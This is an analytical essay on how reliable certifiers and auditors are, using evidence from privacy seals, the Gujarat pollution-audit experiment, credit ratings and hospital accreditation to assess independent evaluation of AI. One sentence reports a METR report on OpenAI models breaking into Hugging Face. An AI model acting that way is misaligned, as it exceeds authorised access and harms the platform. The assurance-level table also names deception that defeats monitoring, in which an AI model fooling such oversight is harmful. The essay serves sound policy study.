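When unsound firms are more likely than sound ones to apply for a badge, which economists call adverse selection, the badge can be a reason to trust a firm less. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of firms are sound, and that one in ten sound firms applies for a badge, compared with one in five unsound firms. The certifier passes 95% of the sound applicants and 60% of the unsound ones, so 9.5% of all sound firms and 12% of all unsound firms hold the badge. A customer who sees the badge should lower her confidence that the firm is sound from 80% to 76%, even though the certifier was better than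 chance at telling sound applicants from unsound ones.

Something similar seems to have happened with website privacy seals. TRUSTe, founded in 1997 as a non-profit, sold seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites with and without these seals among roughly half a million of the most visited sites. He judged them using data from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

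| | Sites | Untrustworthy, by SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, though most sites with the seal were trustworthy. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of domain, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

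BBBOnLine, a rival, did better. It examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. But this result rests on only three bad sites, and the advantage was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimated effect was reversed, though also not significant. BBBOnLine was also slow, and had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote. It later closed to new applicants.

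TRUSTe's membership seems to have worsened as it grew. SiteAdvisor's tests rated none of its 28 members in January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman applied recent ratings to the old lists, so these figures reflect changes in membership, not in any site's behavior. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that worse sites could profit from it while visitors were slow to notice. Enforcement was also light. Edelman cites a report of two revocations in ten years, and found that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led TRUSTe to require a change from a member.

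SiteAdvisor did not test what the seal promised, which is a real weakness in the study. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That may be true, but then he was partly measuring their misunderstanding. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe objected that an accreditation programme will err towards trusting companies, while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way. It added that one of four bad sites he had named had never held a seal and was on its customer list only because of a database error. That means the site is not evidence against the seal, but the error could still have misled anyone who relied on the list.

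In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged a different failing, that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe (2014) answered that these were under 10% of the reviews due in that period, all for clients on multi-year agreements, and that it had fixed the process. The company paid $200,000, and the FTC (2015) made the settlement final the following March. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, the agency said the sum reflected a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews.

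Visitors could not tell a seal backed by a recent review from one whose review had never happened, although the case does not establish that any of the unreviewed sites had broken its privacy promises. Users of AI listings could easily face the same problem, since models change much faster than privacy policies. TRUSTe reached another settlement in 2017, over allegations by New York's attorney general that it had failed to check most or all of 32 customers' websites for trackers on their children's pages, according to the law firm Hunton (2017).

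This may not fully carry over to AI, because TRUSTe had well over a thousand members and sold to firms whose customers knew little about privacy, while AI evaluators are few and the developers who hire them are experts. California's AB 1405 also avoids selection once registration becomes compulsory, but only because good and bad auditors alike will have to register. SB 813 is more exposed to selection because it is voluntary, so how informative its listings are depends heavily on how many weak applicants the state turns away.

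### What a certifier gains by revealing little

A certifier that could measure quality precisely might still choose not to publish what it found. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) showed that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

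A simplified case shows how a certifier can profit from revealing nothing. Sellers have goods worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and each seller knows what its own good is worth. Buyers don't know, and assume that a good without a certificate is worth nothing. If the certifier publishes exact values, a seller will pay the fee only if its good is worth more than the fee. The certifier's best fee is then $50, which half the sellers pay, so it earns an average of $25 per seller. If it instead gives every good the same certificate, buyers will pay $50 for any certified good, because that is the average value. Every seller will then pay a fee of just under $50, because buyers would otherwise assume its good is worthless, and the certifier earns nearly twice as much as before.

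If some goods are harmful and buyers would pay to avoid them, the certifier needs a minimal standard that keeps those goods out, or the certificate loses value.

Lizzeri's result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model has only one certifier, and Lizzeri also found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. It assumes that sellers know their own quality perfectly, whereas AI developers often learn what a system can do only by testing it. It also treats quality as fixed in advance. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let sellers choose quality and found that a certifier then raises it, though not as far as full information would. The model therefore doesn't predict that a state agency or an AI industry group will reveal nothing. It does show that a credential can attract many customers while carrying almost no information,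 so demand for a listing is poor evidence of its worth.

Pass/fail labels are common where sellers can choose whether to participate. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality, compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives expected energy use and cost.

However, competition has the drawback that sellers can choose their certifier. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, considered certifiers that differ in how much weight they give the seller's interests relative to users' interests. The seller picks a certifier, which gives an opinion and may demand changes, and users then decide whether to adopt the product. A tough certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more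 users or lets the seller charge more.

The seller therefore wants a certifier just tough enough to convince its customers. The more attractive the product already is, the friendlier the certifier can be and the fewer concessions the seller has to make. In AI, this would mean that the best-known developers, whose models customers want anyway, least need a demanding evaluator, so choosing a friendly one doesn't prove that a developer's model is bad.

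Lerner and Tirole are wary of regulation. In their model, it can't improve on private choices when a product is mildly attractive, and partial regulation does harm when the product is more attractive. But users in their model know roughly how tough each certifier is and decide whether to adopt the product. Someone who dies in an attack that an AI model made easier had no part in that decision. The case for letting developers choose their evaluator is weaker when strangers bear the risk. Strangers also bore the risk with credit ratings, where lenient grades harmed many people besides the investors who had relied on them.

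### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest, impartial evaluator can find only what its access allows. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this limit explicit. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

| Level | Typical time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with some filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
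| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
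| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the computing hardware; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, and described it as the peak of current practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

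An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company tells it at face value. Some other professions would not call that an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. AAL-2 also requires accredited evaluators, but there can't be many of these until someone sets up an accreditation programme. At AAL-3, someone other than the company under audit must pay for the work.

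The Bayesian example gave each evaluator a single rate for passing false claims, but the rate depends on why the claim is false. If a developer's staff have misread their own test results, an AAL-2 auditor has a good chance of noticing. If the developer is hiding a more dangerous model, AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors would probably pass the claim almost as often as if it were true. An AAL-1 pass should therefore reassure someone who trusts the company but worries about mistakes, and hardly change the mind of someone who suspects it of lying.

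Brundage and colleagues also designed the higher levels to catch riskier models that a developer uses only internally, and changes it makes after the audit.

These levels rest on expert judgement about what each kind of access makes possible. Nobody has measured how often auditors at each level approve false claims, so readers can't get the numbers they need for Bayes' rule from the levels. An audit that uses an invalid test is also unreliable even if the auditor has deep access. But readers can use the levels to rank two audits, which they can't do with a bare listing.

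This is because a listing applies to the evaluator, while an assurance level applies to a particular piece of work. Larkfield, the invented biosecurity firm, could spend three weeks sending questions to one developer's model and eight months in another developer's offices, reading logs and interviewing staff. Its registry entry would be the same for both. On the estimates above, the longer job might cost two or three times as much, and a developer that only wants to announce that a listed evaluator examined its model has no reason to pay for it.

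## Who chooses and pays the evaluator, and how much does it matter?

A developer that hires its own evaluator can choose the cheapest firm or the one least likely to embarrass it. Economists have measured how much this can distort an auditor's findings, though not in AI. The best study covered polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

In 1996, the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards seemed strong. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could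 lose its certification.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audit results unreliable. A factory could reportedly buy an audit for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

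### The experiment in Gujarat

The economists worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
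- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of these factories, without the auditors knowing that this might happen. The economists could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the factories were emitting.

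| | Old system, airborne particles | Old system, all pollutants | New system, all pollutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the legal limit | 41% | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 93% | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a "within the limit" report was true, at best | 44% | 66% | 92% |
| Share of over-limit readings that auditors passed, at least | 88% | 65% | 14% |

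The first two rows come from the study's figures, and the last two are calculated from them. Under the old system, 41 of every 100 readings of airborne particles were truly within the limit, but auditors reported 93 as within it. Even if those 93 included all 41 compliant readings, a reader who saw "compliant" should have been only 44% confident that it was true. Without the report, the reader should have been 41% confident, so the audit justified an increase of at most three percentage points.

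In the invented example used earlier to explain Bayes' rule, lax evaluators passed 70% of false claims and strict ones passed 10%. The share of false claims that Gujarat's auditors passed seems to have fallen most of the way from 70% to 10%.

The differences between the auditors' readings and the back-checks mostly favoured the factory. Pollution varies from day to day, which could make an honest auditor's reading differ from a back-check, but those differences should go in both directions. Auditors under the old system also reported 73% of their particle readings just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. The exact rates may not hold for every factory under the old system, because the economists prioritised back-checking factories whose auditors also worked under the new one.

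The new system cut false reports of compliance by 81%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer compliant readings at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement probably didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. A few extremely dirty factories also account for part of the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when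 the economists cap the most extreme readings. More honest audits led factories to clean up mainly where a bad report was likely to lead to punishment, and the same would probably be true of AI developers.

### What the experiment can't separate

The economists introduced the changes together because 473 factories were too few to test each one separately. The Gujarat experiment is therefore not proof that either central payment or random assignment works on its own.

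In the study, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks also had an effect, since auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at factories still under the old rules.

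The economists doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money, or share it with the client, and still invent figures. They also think the other changes depended on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, back-checks leave lenient auditors with a reputation that wins them business. If the state assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measurement, auditors will still cut corners.

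The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. But the economists estimated its cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, though they describe these figures as far from definitive.

Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and standard procedures for measuring them, so a second team could say with some confidence that the first was wrong. Back-checks of AI evaluations would be less decisive than those of pollution audits where evaluators disagree about how to measure a danger.

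### Credit ratings and clothing factories

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears that AI auditing will repeat the mistakes of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. The seller of a bond usually pays for its rating. Before the 2008 crash, sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

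The pressure could penalize good work, not just fail to reward it. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that part of the ratings market "actually penalizes quality". Sellers gave their business to whichever agency would award the top grade for the smallest cushion against losses, so an agency that required a larger one lost the work.

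Bringing in more agencies, a natural remedy, seems to have made credit ratings worse. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the industry when Fitch became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Moody's and S&P then gave higher ratings, which tracked the yields investors demanded less closely and predicted default less well. This was not an experiment, so other changes in the market could have contributed, but the pattern is what one would expect if clients choose the agency and prefer a good grade.

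Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies that link the bias to money. In one, a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

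A much larger study of factory inspections found a smaller effect. Clothing brands and other buyers often hire "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, carried out by one large firm at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did (about 5.9 per audit, compared with 6.5).

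The authors compared audits of the same factory, so the result doesn't simply reflect better factories being more likely to pay for their own audits. They also say that buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and that interviews suggested this decision was unrelated to how well the supplier behaved. But they were studying the auditors, and included who paid only as a control. They also had no back-checks, so they could count the violations that auditors reported but not the ones that auditors missed.

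The effect of payment was much smaller than the change in Gujarat, although the studies measure different things, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The difference may be partly because the Gujarati factories chose their auditors, whereas these suppliers seem mostly to have paid for audits that the buyer had ordered. If so, the power to choose the auditor distorts reports more than payment does. That is an inference from two very different settings, and neither study tested it.

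Short and colleagues also found that audits yielded 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Returning auditors may have become friends with the staff, or they may tend to look for the same problems they found last time. Either would be a problem for "embedded" AI evaluators, who would work inside one company for months. But teams with more in-house training reported more violations, so some apparent leniency may be a lack of skill.

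### Access as payment

Some of the best-known AI evaluators don't depend on developers for their income. METR, a non-profit, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on how the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round the same month and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

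This kind of funding does not make an evaluator fully independent. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of California's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that she has also heard that evaluators watch what they say because they hope the companies will give them access again.

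Neither identified a finding that an evaluator had softened or left out, so these remarks are evidence that evaluators face pressure, but not that it changed what they reported. The remarks are still credible, because evaluators have no obvious reason to exaggerate how dependent they are.

Access can be harder to replace than money, because a foundation can fund an evaluator if a developer stops paying, but only the developer can share its unreleased models. Under the Gujarat scheme, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure, so it had to let some auditor in. No American law puts similar pressure on AI developers to admit evaluators, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to work with the evaluator again.

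In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the power to decide what and how to test from control over the models, computing power and money that testing requires. In the 12 African evaluation projects they examined from 2022 to 2025, evaluators who designed the work but did not control these resources had at most partial independence.

The paper also describes a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Crediting the Kenyan researchers as co-authors doesn't show that they could have repeated the test or checked its results on their own.

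The 12 projects are a small sample, and the main result is partly true by definition, because the framework counts evaluators as independent only if they can continue without permission from whoever supplies their resources. The result is still useful for judging a listed evaluator. A disclosure that METR took no fee doesn't show who could cut off its access. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, covers the terms of a particular evaluation, so it can't show whether the developer will invite the evaluator back after a harsh report.

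### The dismissals at OpenAI

The more thorough an audit is, the more it depends on what the developer's staff will tell the auditor. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators.

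Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees and to outsiders. He feared the company would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding external assessors, was finalising contracts with them, and would announce the details within weeks. It also pointed to its existing work with METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

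The two explanations for the dismissals could both be partly right, since an employee who tells an evaluator something useful may also break a confidentiality rule. Neither account establishes exactly what the employees shared or whether an evaluator was entitled to it. Whatever led to the dismissals, other employees have reason to be cautious unless someone states clearly what they may tell an evaluator.

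California's November report recommended extending AI whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Those protections might help people who report wrongdoing, but it is less clear that they would cover an employee who answers an evaluator's question in more detail than the company would like.

### Ways to reduce the dependence

The mildest remedy is to make auditors disclose their financial relationships, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They also propose standard terms of engagement, to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

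Disclosure helps readers who would otherwise assume that an evaluator is independent, but they still can't tell which reports are wrong. It was common knowledge in Gujarat that factories paid their auditors, and the regulator responded by giving the audits little more than a formal review. As a result, honest auditors' reports counted for no more than dishonest ones.

A revenue cap would limit how much of an evaluator's income could come from a single developer. Suppose Larkfield, the invented biosecurity firm, may take no more than 15% of its income from any one developer, and only five developers need its tests. At least 25% of its income would then have to come from elsewhere. Larkfield could survive losing one client, but it would still need that client's permission to test the client's next model, and it might worry that a harsh report would put off the other four.

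Another approach is to pay evaluators from a common fund. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to contribute to one, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. For now, Anthropic is paying directly for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards. CNBC reports that Anthropic justified this by citing the urgency of the work and said funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic is also discussing a trial of parts of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money.

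A common fund only helps if the developer doesn't control who receives the money. If the developer still picks the evaluator and the fund just pays the bill, an evaluator that wants more work would still have reason to please the developer. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about factories, which could still shop for a favourable auditor if payment were central but auditors weren't randomly assigned. SB 813 has a similar gap. It bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor could still favour the developer in the hope of another contract.

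California's November report recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, not to evaluators. CalCompute could help evaluators that can't afford computing power, but it couldn't give them access to a developer's unreleased models. Developers would also pay a larger surcharge if they commissioned more auditing, whereas a levy based on a developer's size would raise money without discouraging audits.

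The report's most radical suggestion is that the state should consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. This is the closest American proposal to what happened in Gujarat, and it would take away the developer's power to choose. It would be difficult to do well. If only two or three firms can test for a particular danger, a developer can guess which one it will get, even if the assignment is random. A new evaluator also needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields like financial auditing, assignments might need to last longer than a year, though this would also give auditors and companies time to become friendly.

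Developers may also cooperate less with auditors they didn't choose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement, and that assessors then struggle to get deeper changes made. But if developers listen more willingly to evaluators they chose, the reason may be that those evaluators raise fewer objections.

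In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They urged leading AI companies to rely on evaluators who have full control over what they write and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Some signatories work as evaluators and would benefit from that access, but the letter's demands would also restrict them.

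A false claim is less likely to pass several evaluators than one. Suppose three lax evaluators would each pass a false claim 70% of the time. If all three examine it and publish their results, and their errors are independent, the chance that they all pass it is 34% (0.7³). With three strict evaluators, who each pass 10% of false claims, the chance is 0.1%. But some true claims will also fail at least once. If each evaluator passes 95% of true claims, about 14% of true claims will receive at least one unfavourable report.

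The evaluators' errors won't be fully independent. Evaluators that use the same public tests will miss the same dangers, and fear of losing access could affect all of them. A developer could also choose three friendly evaluators. The proposal works best if someone else picks at least one of them, or if the developer has to accept any qualified group that applies. The proposal would also be expensive, and each additional team with full access would increase the risk of leaked secrets.

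### Competing verifiers, or a race to the minimum?

Fathom, a non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, has promoted independent verification organizations since June 2025 and helped draft the provisions about them in the FRONTIER Act. In Fathom's model, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private verifiers to test for them. Developers that opt in choose a licensed verifier, and those it certifies gain some protection from lawsuits. A verifier can lose its licence if it fails to secure these outcomes.

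The case for this model is that private firms can develop tests faster than a government can, and that competition gives them a reason to do so. Freedman also argues that verifiers could separate factual questions about AI systems from political decisions about what to do with the answers. But he told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

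In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that a licence won't prevent this. He expects verifiers to meet the government's minimum standard and then compete on speed and price, because a client gains little from anything stricter. His main example is the rating agencies, which also had government recognition. An agency that refused to give a top rating lost business immediately, while the penalties for inaccurate ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

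Scholl adds that penalties in accounting are often small. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined $745,000. Clients did abandon Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. AI could soon have the same problem. If a state licensed three capable verifiers, it would be reluctant to revoke any of their licences, and the verifiers would know this.

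He also expects customers to be a weak check. The buyer of a building wants strict fire inspections because she could lose the building. But some buyers of AI systems may prefer a lenient verifier, since many of the people a dangerous system could harm are not its customers.

The history of credit ratings supports Scholl, but some evidence favors Freedman. Duflo and colleagues mention a companion study, which found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's unreformed market. Some clients evidently wanted a report that others would believe. A developer that sells to banks or hospitals, or its insurers, might want the same. But in Gujarat this demand was far too weak to make the audits reliable.

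Assigning verifiers at random, as some reformers proposed for rating agencies, could answer Scholl's objection, but he argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science. A verifier that spent a year developing a better test would get no more work than one that reused an old test, so it would have no financial reason to make the effort. On this view, a government must choose between honest verifiers and inventive ones, while Fathom's model relies on verifiers being both.

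The objection is serious, but it assumes that only the client can reward good work. In Gujarat, the reward came from the central fund. Auditors had no influence over which factories they got, yet the most accurate half earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter. An AI scheme could also pay more for accuracy, or assign more work to verifiers that do well in back-checks and proficiency tests.

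That would reward accuracy, which is only part of what Scholl and Freedman have in mind. Gujarat's auditors followed a fixed procedure for a fixed list of pollutants and scored well by matching the back-checkers. An AI evaluator that invents a better test may find a danger that the standard method misses, and back-checkers using the standard method would mark that evaluator as inaccurate. To reward discoveries, the organiser would need to hide dangers well in proficiency tests and pay more to the evaluators that find them. Even then, evaluators would have most reason to look for the kinds of danger that the organiser knows how to plant.

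## Did accreditation work in older fields, and who checked the accreditors?

Proposals for overseeing AI evaluators borrow from industries that have used accreditors and certifiers for decades. Researchers have studied a few of these industries closely enough to say whether those with the credential had better results and, in some cases, what was found when someone repeated the checker's work.

### Accredited hospitals

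An American hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, must show that it meets basic standards of quality and safety. A state agency can inspect the hospital, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor to do so. About 75% of hospitals choose a private accreditor, and the largest, the Joint Commission, has more than 80% of the market.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state inspection. The study used records of 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over, and adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and poverty, and for each hospital's size, location and type.

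| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

By the study's own thresholds, only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant. The difference in medical deaths was not (p = 0.03, against a threshold of 0.0125 set to account for four comparisons). Still, the data are compatible with anything from one to eight fewer deaths per 1,000 patients at accredited hospitals, and eight would matter a great deal. The study can't show that accreditation caused any difference, because hospitals choose between accreditation and state inspection, and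 the two groups differed: 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones. Lam and colleagues expected better-resourced hospitals to seek accreditation, which should have made accreditation look more effective than it is.

The study also didn't compare inspected hospitals with uninspected ones. State agencies made unannounced visits to their hospitals every year, and the Joint Commission made them to its hospitals every 18 to 36 months. The result is therefore evidence that a private credential adds little to public inspection, but it isn't evidence against inspection itself.

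Pellegrini (2019), replying to Lam and colleagues in a column for the American College of Surgeons, defended accreditation by citing a larger literature. Of 170 articles with a statistical analysis, he counted 135 that favoured accreditation or certification and only four that were negative. He argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. That is fair to the accreditors, but patients choosing a hospital mostly want to know whether they are less likely to die there. Counting articles also gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and researchers may be less likely to publish findings of no effect.

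The systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covered 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found benefits, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. The favourable results on mortality came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish, and some of them compared hospitals that complied well with hospitals that complied badly. Those comparisons link compliance with fewer deaths, but that link could exist even if the accreditor's visit changed nothing. Results elsewhere are mixed. A South Korean study, *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, found somewhat lower mortality after heart attacks in accredited hospitals but no benefit for readmissions or length of stay. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, which followed hospitals over time, found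 no significant gains and a possible, unexplained rise in deaths.

I find one further result more informative than any of these counts.

In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied the weeks when Joint Commission inspectors visited. According to Lam and colleagues, mortality fell among patients admitted in those weeks and then returned to its usual level. Hospitals can evidently do better while inspectors are present, but a credential that lasts up to three years doesn't sustain the improvement.

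### Who checked the hospital accreditors

Since 1972, US law has required federal health officials to check the work of the Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor, and the requirement now covers its competitors. For most of that time, the checks used a good method, in which state inspectors repeated the whole inspection within 60 days without knowing what the accreditor had found. Economists later used the same idea to check pollution auditors in Gujarat.

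Hospital accreditors often missed serious deficiencies. GAO's *Medicare* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had rechecked. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of them, and the Joint Commission, which had accredited the hospitals, had missed the problem in 123 of those 157 (78%).

Federal officials publish a different figure, the "disparity rate", which makes accreditors look better. According to the Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates*, this is the number of inspections that missed a serious deficiency divided by all the inspections rechecked, including those of hospitals with nothing wrong. On the 2004 figures, the rate would be about 25% (123 of 500). Plunkett's *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* reports that it had reached 46% by fiscal year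 2016, up from 38% and 39% in earlier years. Accreditors must therefore have missed serious deficiencies at 46% or more of the deficient hospitals rechecked that year.

Some of the disagreement is innocent, since a hospital can change in 60 days and state inspectors also make mistakes. A broken fire door is also a different kind of problem from a negligent surgeon. But a gap this large and persistent should have had consequences for the accreditors.

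CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, graded accreditors on paperwork. Its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) describes scores for sending letters on time, putting the right information in them and keeping a database up to date. Accreditors averaged between 85% and 99% on these measures from 2017 to 2019. CMS retired the measures in 2020 and acknowledged that they hadn't assessed how well accreditors judged compliance.

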